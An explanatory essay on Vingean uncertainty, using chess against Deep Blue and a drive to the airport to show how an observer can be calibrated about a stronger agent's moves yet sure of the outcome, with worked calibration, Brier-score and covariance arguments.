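# Calibrated beliefs about a stronger agent's moves, and why they do not say who will win

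## What is puzzling about predicting a stronger player?

Vingean uncertainty, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is when an observer is unsure what a more capable agent will do next but fairly sure how things will end. The standard example is a weak chess player facing Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. The player cannot predict the program's next move but expects to lose. Both probability theory and the study of artificial agents have to address what a reasoner may believe about something that calculates better than the reasoner does.

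The weak player does know something about the next move. In *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence who was then playing perhaps two games of chess a year, listed what he could still guess about Kasparov's play. He expected Kasparov to win, and he thought a game was more likely to open with the king's pawn advancing two squares than with the pawn in front of the king's knight doing so. He was confident that Kasparov would avoid, if he could, any move that allowed checkmate on the next turn. He also expected Kasparov not to leave his queen where an opponent could take it, but he was much less sure of this, because a queen sacrifice might have a purpose that a weak player misses.

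That last guess is the odd one, because Yudkowsky held it with far more confidence than any guess about which piece Kasparov would move next, even though it concerns an event dozens of moves away that depends on the moves in between. Events further in the future are usually harder to predict, as next month's weather is harder to predict than tomorrow's.

### Why the weak player cannot name every move

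If the weak player could predict exactly which move Deep Blue would make in any position, the player could make those same moves against any opponent and be as strong as Deep Blue. Since the player is weaker, the player must be unable to predict Deep Blue's exact move in some positions.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* generalizes this to say that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. (Arbital is a reference site whose topics include the theory of advanced artificial agents.) The rule leaves out simple games such as noughts and crosses, where an attentive child can learn to play without error and no opponent can then play better. Chess is far too large for anyone to learn in that way.

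The argument rules out predicting the stronger player's move correctly in every position, but it allows for many correct predictions. When Deep Blue is in check and has only one legal reply, even a beginner can predict the move. Being hard to predict also does not establish intelligence, since, as *More on predicting agents* observes, a true random number generator is harder to predict than anyone and is not intelligent. Nor does predicting a stronger player's moves guarantee playing as well, because the predictor must also recognise that the moves are good. The same essay imagines Alice, who favours teamwork, and Bob, who favours independence. Each can predict what the other will do, but each thinks their own way is better, and one of them is wrong. Similarly, a chess player who foresaw Deep Blue's queen sacrifice but thought it was a blunder would play something else.

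Exact prediction also requires more than equal strength. Yudkowsky points out that to predict every move of a human opponent, he would have to reproduce that opponent's errors and limitations, which would make the task one of psychology rather than chess.

A reader of Arbital's article raised a different objection. Deep Blue is a program, so a person with enough paper could carry out its computations by hand and arrive at its exact move. This is true in principle, and Arbital allows for it by specifying prediction "without machine aid". The reader conceded that the principle may hold where time is short, which seems to be all the principle requires. Someone who finished the hand calculation could play Deep Blue's move, and in that sense would play as well as Deep Blue, but extremely slowly. "Weaker" therefore has to mean working out less of what follows from the same board in the time allowed.

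### From a rejected story to Deep Blue

The principle began as a remark about fiction. After publishing "Bookworm, Run!", Vinge thought that the important story would be its sequel, about the first human being with an amplified mind. He never wrote it. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell told him, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge recounted this in *True Names and Other Dangers*, in a passage quoted at length in Arbital's *Vinge's Law*, and advised writers to keep such characters offstage or show them as children or in disguise. Yudkowsky later stated the lesson as a law that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors.

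Authors can cheat a little when they write a character smarter than themselves, by planting the means of solving a problem several chapters early or choosing only problems that the character can solve. The novelist Larry Niven observed that a character may solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months, so a superhumanly fast mind is easier to write than a superhumanly good one. This is the pen-and-paper objection applied to writing, since extra time makes up for some of the ability the author lacks.

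Vinge went much further. He wrote that once greater-than-human intelligences exist, extrapolation breaks down and the world passes beyond our understanding. Yudkowsky responded in two essays on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, "Expected Creative Surprises" (24 October 2008) and "Aiming at the Target" (26 October 2008). He agreed that we cannot foresee a smarter agent's individual actions, but resisted Vinge's conclusion. Arbital's article "Vingean uncertainty" later named the idea. It opens with Vinge's passage and then rejects the view that people can know nothing about minds better than their own. It argues that Deep Blue's programmers gave up the ability to foresee the program's moves when they made it stronger than themselves, but still knew that it would steer the game towards positions it counted as wins.

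Soares and Fallenstein then included the idea in a technical research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Its section on "Vingean Reflection" directly follows one on "Logical Uncertainty". Vingean reflection is reasoning about a system, possibly one's own successor, whose exact outputs one cannot predict.

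Deep Blue and Kasparov played two matches. Kasparov won the first, in 1996, by 4–2, but lost one game, which a reader's comment on Arbital's *Deep Blue* identifies as the first game a program ever won against a reigning world champion. Deep Blue won the 1997 rematch by 3.5–2.5, according to *Chess and Informatics*, a set of university lecture slides. A note at the foot of the Arbital article on Vingean uncertainty conflates the two matches, saying that Deep Blue took the world championship in 1996. The error doesn't affect the argument, which requires only a program much stronger than the person watching it.

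### The drive to the airport

The same puzzle arises outside chess. In *Belief in Intelligence*, another of the 2008 essays, Yudkowsky imagines visiting a distant city where a local friend drives him to the airport. Yudkowsky does not know the neighbourhood, so he cannot predict whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight on at each junction, even as the car approaches it. Yet he is sure enough that they will reach the airport to rely on the ride to catch his flight. If the friend lived across town, every turn might be different, but Yudkowsky would still predict that they would arrive at the airport.

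We ordinarily predict an outcome by working through the steps that lead to it. An astronomer who wants to know where the planets will be next year starts from a model of all the major bodies in the Solar System and runs it forward step by step. Some problems allow a shortcut. If a coin starts heads up and turns over once a minute, it will show heads after 100 minutes because 100 is even, and nobody has to picture each turn to see this. But the same shortcut also works for the steps along the way, so we can tell just as easily that the coin will show tails after 37 minutes. The passenger's method, by contrast, predicts that the car will reach the airport but not which way it will go at the next junction, and he can use it without even knowing where the drive began.

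The step-by-step method would badly underestimate the passenger's chance of reaching the airport. Suppose the route has ten junctions, and he gives each of the three options a one-in-three chance at every junction. If each turn is independent of the others, all 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 possible sequences of turns are equally likely. Suppose fifty of them lead to the airport. Someone with a street map who used this method would put the chance of arrival at 50 in 59,049, which is less than one in a thousand, while the passenger is rightly almost certain of arriving.

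The passenger's confidence comes from what he knows about the driver, a friend who wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city well enough to follow it. Knowing the city is a very abstract relation between the driver and the streets, since the passenger can believe it holds without being able to name a single street.

One reader who replied to *Belief in Intelligence* found this no stranger than a thermostat. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature indefinitely, but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The results of all control systems are predictable in this way because the system selects its actions to produce the result, so anyone who knows this can predict the result without predicting the actions. This seems correct as an account of the world, and it makes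 the drive much less mysterious, but it does not explain how one person's beliefs about the actions and the result can be consistent. A chess game consists of its moves, so it seems that a person's probabilities for the moves should already determine their probability for the result.

Sometimes the probabilities for the separate steps are enough to predict the outcome. Another reader of the essay gave the example of a pinball machine, where no one can calculate the ball's path off the bumpers but everyone knows it will finish in the hole at the bottom. This resembles the drive, but a later reply in the same discussion pointed out the difference. Take a simplified machine in which the ball meets ten pegs on its way down and bounces left or right at each with even odds. Each path has a probability of 1 in 1,024. All 1,024 paths end at the bottom, so their probabilities add up to 1, and we can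 be certain of the outcome without knowing about any goal. Probabilities for Kasparov's separate moves do not add up to a win in this way, because one also has to know that he is trying to win.

### Beliefs about moves and beliefs about results

The *observer* assigns probabilities to the *stronger agent*'s moves. Both see the same position, but the stronger agent has more computing ability and works out more of the position's consequences.

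A *probability distribution over legal moves* gives each move the rules allow a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers sum to 1. *Calibration* is agreement between these numbers and how often things happen. If a weather forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days to which she gives a 30% chance of rain. If an observer of chess is calibrated, the moves he gives a 10% chance are played about one time in ten over many games.

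An *action-level belief* is the observer's probability for what the agent will do next, and an *outcome-level belief* is its probability for how things will end. An observer can hold identical action-level beliefs about two players and still expect one to beat the other. Yudkowsky asks what he would predict if Kasparov played a lesser grandmaster, whom he calls Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so in any position he would guess the best move he could find, whoever was playing. Yet he expects Kasparov to win. His belief that Kasparov is the better player can be tested only through the probability he gives to final positions that are wins for Kasparov, as against draws and wins for Mr. G. A run of victories for Mr. G would count heavily against that belief.

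The remaining two terms concern what the observer has not worked out. *Logical omniscience* is certainty about every logical consequence of what one knows. A logically omniscient person who glanced at the printed digits of a sudoku would immediately know the completed grid, because the digits and the rules determine it. Standard probability theory requires this of every reasoner, who must assign a probability of 1 to whatever follows from what they know. *Logical uncertainty*, which is normal for people, is being unsure of a fact that follows from what one knows because one has not yet derived it. A shopper whose long receipt has the total torn off can see every price but may still be unsure whether the sum exceeds £60.

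Unlike the passenger, who lacks facts about the city that a map would supply, the chess player can see the whole board and knows the rules. The position and the rules already determine whether either side can force a win. Deep Blue's reply likewise follows from its program and the position, as noted in the pen-and-paper objection, so even someone who had the program would still have logical uncertainty about the move.

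Yudkowsky and Arbital both trace the puzzle to the observer's lack of logical omniscience. An imagined opponent that drew every move at random from the observer's own probabilities for Deep Blue's moves would be easy to beat, and they argue that a logically omniscient observer could not have such different expectations about this opponent and Deep Blue. But the comparison is convincing only if the observer's probabilities are reasonably well calibrated, and it is not obvious that a weak player's can be.

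## Can an observer be calibrated about moves it cannot foresee?

A weak player who knows only the rules of chess can give perfectly calibrated probabilities for Deep Blue's moves by treating every legal move as equally likely. White has 20 legal moves at the start of a game, so the player gives each one a probability of 5%. Exactly one of the 20 is played, which is 5% of them. If Deep Blue later has 37 legal moves, the player gives each one a probability of 1 in 37, and again exactly one is played. Arbital describes this uniform forecast as "guaranteed to be well-calibrated", and Yudkowsky gave the same answer in 2008 to anyone who doubted that a poor player could be calibrated about Kasparov.

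The guarantee follows from arithmetic. Over 40 positions with 20 legal moves each, the player makes 800 forecasts of 5%, and 40 of them come true, one per position. The same would hold if the opponent were a beginner or chose moves at random.

Whether the forecast is calibrated depends on how we count. In a *pooled count*, we group all the moves that were given a 5% chance and measure what share of them were played. We could instead track one specific move, such as White opening by advancing the king's pawn two squares. Suppose a grandmaster opens this way in 40% of his games and never opens by advancing the pawn in front of the king's knight two squares. The uniform forecast gives each move 5%, which is much too low for the first and too high for the second, but these errors cancel in the pooled count.

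### The coin that lands heads 99% of the time

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay thought a definition of calibration this easy to satisfy must be flawed. Suppose a coin lands heads 99% of the time. A forecaster who gives heads and tails 50% each is calibrated, because one of the two happens on every toss and so half of the 50% forecasts come true. If the forecaster instead says 49.9% for heads and 50.1% for tails, the 49.9% forecasts come true 99% of the time and the 50.1% forecasts only 1% of the time, which looks like terrible calibration. The reader concluded that calibration was too sensitive to be of much use.

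Distinguishing calibration from resolution solves the problem. Resolution is how well the forecasts separate cases that turn out differently. The *Brier score* depends on both. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so a perfect forecaster scores 0.

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, split this score into two parts. They put all the events that received the same forecast into one bin, with the forecast as the bin's label. The *calibration score* is the average squared gap between a bin's label and the frequency with which its events happened. The *refinement score* is the average variance inside the bins, which is low when nearly everything in a bin turned out the same way. In any bin, the mean squared distance from the label equals the variance plus the square of the gap between the label and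 the bin's average, so

Brier score = refinement score + calibration score.

Resolution is how much the sorting into bins reduces the variance, so better resolution means a lower refinement score. Foster and Hart's example is a town where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% and 0% on alternate days, and another says 50% every day. Both have a calibration score of zero in the long run, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second 0.25.

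Suppose the coin lands heads 990 times in 1,000 tosses. Each toss involves two forecasts, one for heads and one for tails, so the pooled count covers 2,000 forecasts.

| Forecast for heads / tails | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| 49.9% / 50.1% | 0.2411 | 0.0099 | 0.2510 |
| 80% / 20% | 0.0361 | 0.0099 | 0.0460 |
| 99% / 1% | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

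The 50/50 forecaster has a single bin containing heads and tails in equal numbers, with a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Changing the forecasts by a tenth of a percentage point splits this bin into two, one nearly all heads and the other nearly all tails. Each has a variance of 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, but its forecast is now wrong by 0.491. The calibration score therefore jumps to 0.491² = 0.2411, as the reader said. The Brier score hardly moves, because the refinement score falls by nearly as much.

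The 49.9/50.1 forecast is also much easier to fix. Anyone who looked at the record could turn it into an excellent forecast by relabeling its two bins 99% and 1%, whereas relabeling the 50% bin would not separate the heads from the tails. The same reader could not see why 50/50 should count as better than 80/20. Although only the 50/50 forecast is calibrated, its Brier score is far worse.

Changing the definition of calibration can also remove the jump. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, and Finite Recall* (Foster and Hart, 2015) combines nearby forecasts before comparing them with frequencies, so that 49.9% and 50.1% are treated almost as the same forecast. This makes the measure less sensitive to small changes in the forecasts, but the 50/50 forecast still passes when heads and tails are counted together. It fails when only the forecasts for heads are counted, because the forecaster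 has said 50% for something that happens 99% of the time, which gives a calibration score of 0.49², or about 0.24. So the uniform forecast of Deep Blue's moves is calibrated in a rather weak sense.

### Surprise compared with expected surprise

Another reader proposed a different measure in the same discussion. If a forecaster gives probabilities p and the outcome is x, let

C(x) = −log p(x) − H(p).

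The first term, −log p(x), is the *surprise* of the outcome, which is larger when the forecaster thought the outcome less probable. With base-2 logarithms, surprise is measured in bits, and an outcome given a 50% probability has one bit of surprise. The *entropy*, H(p), is the surprise the forecaster expects on average, with each outcome's surprise weighted by its probability. A positive C means that the forecaster was more surprised than expected and so was overconfident, while a negative C means that the forecaster was less surprised than expected and so was underconfident. The forecaster must expect C to be zero on average, since the average of −log p(x) under p is H(p) by definition.

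This measure has no jump. For the 49.9/50.1 forecast, C is about +0.0029 bits when the coin lands heads and −0.0029 when it lands tails. But it has a gap of its own, which some algebra makes plain. If heads comes up with frequency f and the forecaster gives it probability q, the average value of C is

(f − q) × log[(1 − q)/q].

This is zero when q equals f, as it should be, but it is also zero when q is one half, whatever the coin does, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. On our coin, the 80/20 forecast averages −0.38 bits, which correctly marks it as underconfident, but the useless 50/50 forecast scores a perfect zero. Similarly, in chess, if the player gives 5% to each of 20 moves, the surprise and the entropy are both always 4.32 bits, so C is zero whatever move is played and whoever plays it.

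The average C also misses some errors in forecasts that are not uniform. The reader who raised the coin objection imagined an experiment with three possible results, which occur 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. A forecaster who says 45%, 45% and 10% is wrong about the first two by 15 points each, yet the average C is exactly zero, because the forecaster gave those two results the same probability and is equally surprised by either.

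Averaging the surprise without subtracting the entropy fixes both problems. On the 99% coin, the 50/50 forecaster averages one bit of surprise per toss and the 99/1 forecaster only 0.08. This average and the Brier score are both *proper scoring rules*, which means that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities gets the best expected score by stating them. Subtracting the expected score is still useful for testing whether forecasts fit the moves. *Predicating Predictivity*, an essay on detecting chess players who cheat with a computer, adapts a test that the statistician David Spiegelhalter published in 1986. The test subtracts the Brier score expected under the forecasts from the actual one, then divides by the standard deviation. A large result shows that the forecasts do not fit the moves, but a small one is weak evidence of skill, as the uniform forecast shows.

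### What a consistent forecaster must believe about himself

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician A. P. Dawid considered a forecaster who gives a probability each day for an event the next day, such as rain, and learns the result before forecasting again. Dawid proved that a *coherent* forecaster, one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, must give probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run. This holds for the days on which he says 30%, for Mondays, for days that follow rain, and for any other endless selection of days, provided one decides whether to include each day before seeing its weather.

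The reason is that a coherent forecaster cannot foresee his own errors. When he says 30%, he thinks there is a 30% chance that the outcome will exceed his forecast by 0.7 and a 70% chance that it will fall short by 0.3, so his expected error is zero. If anything he knew led him to expect an error in one direction, he would have given a different number. To him, the running total of his errors is therefore a martingale, like a gambler's winnings from a series of fair bets. Dawid divides the first selected error by 1, the second by 2, and so on. The variances of these terms add up to at most ¼ × (1 + ¼ + 1/9 + …) = π²/24. Because this bound is finite, the sum of the terms converges, and a standard lemma then implies that the average error shrinks to zero.

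Dawid saw this as a problem. Suppose that each day the forecaster names a temperature that he thinks tomorrow's maximum has a 50% chance of exceeding, and the maximum exceeds it on 80 of the first 100 days. If he is coherent, he must regard these results as 100 tosses of a fair coin, which have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of giving 80 or more heads. Anyone else would say that his forecasts run too low, but he cannot agree and stay coherent, because he already knew the earlier results when he made each forecast. Real forecasters are often miscalibrated, and Dawid was reluctant to accept a theory of rational belief that made them certain they were calibrated. *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* later took up his question of whether this certainty is rational.

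The statistician Joseph Kadane, whose comment appeared with Dawid's paper, accepted the theorem but doubted that it described anybody, because he thought no human could have the probabilities it assumes. To have them, a person would need to list in advance everything that might ever affect a forecast, including discoveries nobody has yet made, and say how each would change the forecast.

Kadane's reply seems right for chess. Dawid's conditions require a player to have probabilities ready for every way a game might continue, but the weak player makes his up as he sees each position. He therefore isn't justified in being certain that he is calibrated, but he can learn from his record. If he keeps giving 50% to the move he likes best and Kasparov plays it a quarter of the time, he can start giving it 25%.

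### Forecasting an opponent who wants the forecasts to fail

Dawid's theorem concerns what the forecaster believes, and actual events may not match those beliefs. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) showed that for any fixed way of turning past events into forecasts, there is a possible world in which its forecasts are miscalibrated. In Oakes's construction, the chance of rain depends on the forecast and never equals it. When the forecast is 50% or less, the actual chance is 50 points higher, and when the forecast is above 50%, the actual chance is 100% minus the forecast. So it rains on 80% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and on 30% of the days with a forecast of 70%.

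An opponent who sees each forecast before acting can use an even simpler rule, which appears in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022). He makes the event happen if the forecast is below 50% and prevents it otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points. Keeping the forecasts secret doesn't help if the forecaster follows a deterministic rule, because an opponent who knows the rule and the history can work out the next forecast.

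Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treated forecasting as a game against an opponent called Nature, who chooses the outcomes. Nature can keep a forecaster from being calibrated unless he randomises his forecasts. By randomising, he can bring his stated probabilities and the observed frequencies as close together as he likes, whatever sequence Nature chooses.

A simple case shows why randomizing helps. Suppose the forecaster tosses a fair coin each day to choose between forecasting a 49% and a 51% chance of rain, and Nature must settle the weather without seeing the toss. Nature can no longer put the rainy days in the 49% bin and the dry days in the 51% bin, because each day is equally likely to land in either. Over a long run, both bins will contain about the same proportion of rainy days. If that proportion is near one half, both forecasts are nearly right. If it is higher,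 the forecaster can raise both numbers.

Foster and Vohra's later survey, *Calibration* (2011), gives a short form of the general proof. Suppose that Nature had to announce its strategy first, including the odds of any random choices it makes. The forecaster could then calculate the chance of rain each day and state it to the nearest percentage point, and over enough days he would be calibrated to within about a point. The minimax theorem, which covers games where one side's gain is the other's loss, implies that neither side is worse off for announcing its strategy first if both may randomise. So the forecaster must have a single randomised strategy that does equally well whatever strategy Nature uses. The result also extends to events with more than two outcomes, such as chess moves.

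The method can be slow. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) proved in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that, against an opponent who sees everything except the random draws, the best general guarantee is an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T forecasts. At that rate, halving the error takes four times as many forecasts.

The uniform forecast is deterministic, but it is consistent with Oakes's result because it is calibrated only when the forecasts for all outcomes are counted together. If a forecaster gives 50% to rain and 50% to dry weather every day, and every day is dry, then all the forecasts of rain fail and all the forecasts of dry weather come true, so half of the 50% forecasts come true. Oakes's result is about the forecasts of rain alone, which are badly miscalibrated here because they give rain a 50% chance every day and it never rains.

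A strong enough agent could work out a weaker observer's deterministic forecasts in advance and, if it wanted to, make them fail. It could not predict the random draws in Foster and Vohra's method, so the method protects the observer however large the difference in ability. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* states that the guarantee holds when one is forecasting an opponent's behaviour. Deep Blue poses a much milder problem, because it chooses moves to win and would have to pass up good moves to spoil somebody's forecasts.

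Because the guarantee is so strong, passing the test means very little. Foster and Vohra point out that calibration cannot distinguish a forecaster who knows no meteorology from one who knows the true probabilities of the weather. Stricter tests also check the forecasts on many selected subsequences, but calibration alone requires no understanding of the subject.

### What better chess knowledge adds

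Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a quiz of ten yes-or-no questions. One person is 90% sure of each answer and gets one wrong, and another is 80% sure and gets two wrong. Both are calibrated, but the first knows more and has a better Brier score, 0.09 against 0.16.

Chess knowledge improves a forecast of moves in the same way. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and a player with some experience can pick out four that look sensible. He has noticed over many games that Deep Blue plays one of his four sensible moves 80% of the time, so he divides 80% equally among those four, giving each 20%, and divides the remaining 20% among the other 16, giving each 1.25%. He is calibrated because, on average, Deep Blue plays one in five of the moves he marks 20% and one in eighty of the moves he marks 1.25%.

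He is also better informed than the player who gives 5% to every move. *Predicating Predictivity* uses a form of the Brier score that adds up the squared errors over all possible moves, so it runs from 0 to 2. The uniform forecast always scores 0.95 in a position with 20 legal moves. The experienced player scores 0.76 when Deep Blue chooses one of his four moves and 1.14 when it does not, for an average of about 0.84. His average surprise falls from 4.32 bits to 3.12. A stronger player might narrow the four moves to two and improve on both averages. The model in *Predicating Predictivity* sorts the moves by the value a chess program assigns them.

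The experienced player needs chess skill to pick out the four moves, but only a record of past games to find the right probability for them. Foster and Hart's simplest procedure replaces each forecast with how often events given that forecast have happened so far. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the original calibration score, even if an adversary chooses the outcomes, and it preserves whatever sorting the forecaster achieved. A player who always overrates his favourite move can correct its probability this way without finding out what was wrong with the move.

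A weak player cannot learn to sort Deep Blue's likely moves from its unlikely ones just by keeping records. To get a refinement score of zero, he would have to identify Deep Blue's move in every position, which a weaker player cannot do. His weakness at chess therefore limits his resolution, but he can still be as well calibrated as a grandmaster about Deep Blue's moves.

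## Why do the move probabilities leave out who will win?

The *sampling player* is an imagined opponent that picks each move at random according to the observer's probabilities for Deep Blue's move. Arbital calls it RandomBlue. In 2008, Yudkowsky described a version based on his own forecasts of Kasparov's moves, which he called Randomized Yudkowsky-Kasparov. If the observer thinks Deep Blue has a 20% chance of making a particular rook move, he must give the sampling player the same 20% chance of making it, and the same holds for every move on every turn. Yet he expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat the sampling player easily.

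Yudkowsky expected to beat the sampling player because its only chess knowledge is his own, and it uses that knowledge less well than he does. He would always play the best move he could find, while the sampling player would play that move only as often as he expected Kasparov to play it. If he gave that move a probability of 30%, the sampling player would play a different move 70% of the time.

This explains why the sampling player is weak, but not why Deep Blue is strong. The observer assigns the same move probabilities to both opponents, so the belief that Deep Blue will win must have another basis. A game with one move left is enough to identify it.

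### A game with one move left

Let A be the move the agent will play, and let q(x) be the observer's probability that A = x. Let V(x), the value of x to the agent, be 1 if x wins and 0 otherwise. The observer has not worked out V(x), so he treats it as random, with expected value E[V(x)].

The agent's expected result is E[V(A)]. The sampling player draws x with probability q(x), and its draw has nothing to do with which moves are good, so its expected result is the sum of q(x)E[V(x)] over all legal moves. Neither Yudkowsky nor Arbital puts the gap between these two results into a formula, but the algebra is short. Write 1{A = x} for a quantity that is 1 if the agent plays x and 0 if it plays something else. Its expected value is q(x). Only the move the agent actually plays contributes to the sum of 1{A = x}V(x), so that sum equals V(A). Therefore

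E[V(A)] − Σ q(x)E[V(x)] = Σ (E[1{A = x}V(x)] − E[1{A = x}]E[V(x)]) = Σ Cov(1{A = x}, V(x)).

The *covariance* of two quantities, Cov, is the expected value of their product minus the product of their expected values. It is positive when they tend to be high together. Here it measures how strongly the observer expects the agent to play x specifically when x is good. The observer expects to lose because of this link between choice and value, which the move probabilities do not include.

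In Arbital's account of Deep Blue, the probability that Deep Blue plays a move x is the probability that its search rates x above every other move. Deep Blue's choice of x is therefore evidence that x is a good move, which it would not be if x were drawn at random.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there are three legal moves and exactly one of them wins. The observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the knight move wins, 30% for the rook move and 20% for the pawn move. He is sure that the agent will find the winning move, so these are also his probabilities for what the agent will play. The agent is certain to win. The sampling player wins only if it draws the winning move, which has a probability of 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. The three covariances are 0.25, 0.21 and 0.16, and they add up to the gap of 0.62.

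The gap widens quickly when a player must find several good moves in a row. If a player must find the winning move in ten independent positions like this one, the agent still always succeeds, but the sampling player's chance is 0.38<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.00006. The observer, who would play the knight move every time, has a chance of 0.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.001, which is roughly sixteen times higher. This agrees with Yudkowsky's judgement that the sampling player would play far worse than he does.

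One of his readers found it surprising that imitating yourself could work better than imitating a world champion. If someone can predict his own moves reliably, a sampling player built from those predictions would play about as well as he does, so it should beat the sampling player built from his predictions of Kasparov. In the three-move example, the observer knows that he will play the knight move, so the imitation of himself wins 50% of the time. The imitation of the agent wins only 38%, because it often picks moves that the observer thinks are less likely to win.

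Another reader asked whether Kasparov could beat a player that samples its moves from Kasparov's predictions of his own moves. Someone later replied that they thought he would, because the sampling player would occasionally slip. Suppose Kasparov gives 98% to the winning move he will play and 1% to each of two losing moves. The sampling player then chooses the winning move 98% of the time, but it has only a 45% chance of getting through 40 positions without a mistake if each has only one winning move. In real games a different move is less often a mistake, because most positions have several adequate moves. Even so, sampling from a very good forecast produces a noticeably weaker player than the person whose moves it predicts.

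### The same probabilities can go with any result

A player who understands the three-move position perfectly and wants to lose can have exactly the same move probabilities as the agent. When the rook move or the pawn move would win, which happens 50% of the time, he plays the knight move. When the knight move would win, he plays the rook move 60% of the time and the pawn move 40% of the time, which comes to 30% and 20% overall.

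| Player | Knight / rook / pawn move | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that always finds the winning move | 50% / 30% / 20% | 100% |
| Sampling player | 50% / 30% / 20% | 38% |
| Player who always avoids the winning move | 50% / 30% / 20% | 0% |

So the move probabilities in this example are compatible with a win, a loss and everything in between.

The sampling player is closely related to *Thompson sampling*, a method proposed in 1933 for choosing repeatedly among actions with uncertain rewards. Thompson sampling chooses each action with the probability that it is best. In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, Russo and Van Roy (2014) calculated how much reward the method loses on average by not always taking the best action. For each action, their formula multiplies the probability that it is best by how much its expected reward would rise if one learned that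 it was best, then adds up these products. For an agent that always plays the best move, each product equals one of the covariances above. The covariance formula also covers agents that make mistakes.

Thompson sampling is a good method because it learns from its rewards. If the three-move position came up repeatedly with the same winning move, each loss would rule out one move, so a Thompson sampler could lose at most twice. The sampling player in chess does not learn this way. It draws a move from the observer's probabilities for each new position and gets no result until the game is over.

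### From one move to a whole game

In a full game, the value of a move depends on how both sides play afterwards. *Playouts* are one way to estimate that value. A playout continues the game to its end by a fixed rule that takes little compute, and the share of playouts that end in a win estimates the value of the position. Here, the sampling player makes the agent's moves and the observer makes his own.

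Let W be the sampling player's chance of winning from a given position, and let Q(x) be its chance if it must play x now and may then continue as usual. The *advantage* of x is Q(x) − W. It is positive if x is better than what the sampling player does on average. In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002), Kakade and Langford proved a result about such advantages that other researchers now call the *performance difference lemma*. Applied to chess, it means that

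Deep Blue's chance of winning − the sampling player's chance of winning = the expected sum of the advantages of Deep Blue's moves.

In a game between Deep Blue and the observer, W starts at the sampling player's chance of winning from the opening position, say 5%, and ends at 1 if Deep Blue wins and 0 if it doesn't. The total change in W therefore averages Deep Blue's chance of winning minus 5%. Each of Deep Blue's moves changes W by that move's advantage. The observer's replies also change W, but if he plays the same way against both opponents, these changes average zero, because the playouts already include his replies at the right frequencies. The advantages of Deep Blue's moves therefore account for all of the average change in W.

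Kakade and Langford's version of the lemma gives less weight to later rewards. According to *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023), it was one of the first statements of the lemma, and versions for a fixed number of steps are now widespread. The fixed-length versions suit chess better, since a win on move 60 counts as much as a win on move 20. *Improved Regret via Variance-Aware Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs* (2026) proves one by the same kind of cancellation between consecutive steps.

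The version in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) also shows where the observer's puzzle arises. For each move in a position, it multiplies the difference between the two players' probabilities of making that move by Q(x), then adds up the results over all moves and positions. If the observer uses his own forecasts for both players, every difference is zero, and he concludes that Deep Blue and the sampling player are equally strong.

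His mistake is to average the difference before multiplying it by Q(x). Deep Blue will play one particular move, so the correct difference for each move x is 1{A = x} − q(x). Under his own beliefs, this difference has an expected value of zero, but its product with Q(x) does not, because he expects Deep Blue to choose moves for which Q(x) is high. The expected value of the product is Cov(1{A = x}, Q(x)). The gap for a whole game is therefore a sum of the same covariances as in the one-move case, taken over the positions that arise in Deep Blue's games.

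These terms can be very small. Suppose the observer gives Deep Blue a 95% chance of beating him and the sampling player 5%. If Deep Blue makes 45 moves, the gap of 0.9 averages 0.02 per move. Suppose the observer also thinks that two moves are equally likely in each position, and that one has a playout value ten percentage points higher than the other. If Deep Blue plays the better move 70% of the time, its average advantage is (0.7 − 0.5) × 0.1 = 0.02. So believing that Deep Blue is somewhat better than chance at choosing between two plausible moves in every position is enough to support near certainty about the result.

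Kakade and Langford give a more extreme example of how small differences accumulate. An agent starts at the left end of a row of 50 places and must reach the right end. In each place, two of its three actions take it left and one takes it right. An agent that always goes right needs 49 steps, whereas one that chooses at random needs about 10<sup>15</sup> on average. This becomes a forecasting problem if the actions are identical buttons that change places at random after every press. An observer who cannot tell the buttons apart, watching an agent that can and always goes right, can do no better than give each button a probability of one third. These forecasts are calibrated, and the observer can still be certain that the agent will arrive after 49 presses. A player that sampled its moves from those probabilities would need about 10<sup>15</sup> presses on average.

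### What playouts would add to the forecast

If Deep Blue's moves have a positive average advantage, they do better in playouts, on average, than the moves the sampling player draws. The observer could therefore use playouts to improve his move probabilities. Suppose he gives 50% each to a bishop move and a queen move, and the sampling player then wins 30% of playouts after the bishop move and 20% after the queen move. If his records show that Deep Blue chooses the move with the higher playout win rate 70% of the time, he should change his forecast to 70% for the bishop move and 30% for the queen move. His average surprise then falls from 1 bit to 0.88 bits.

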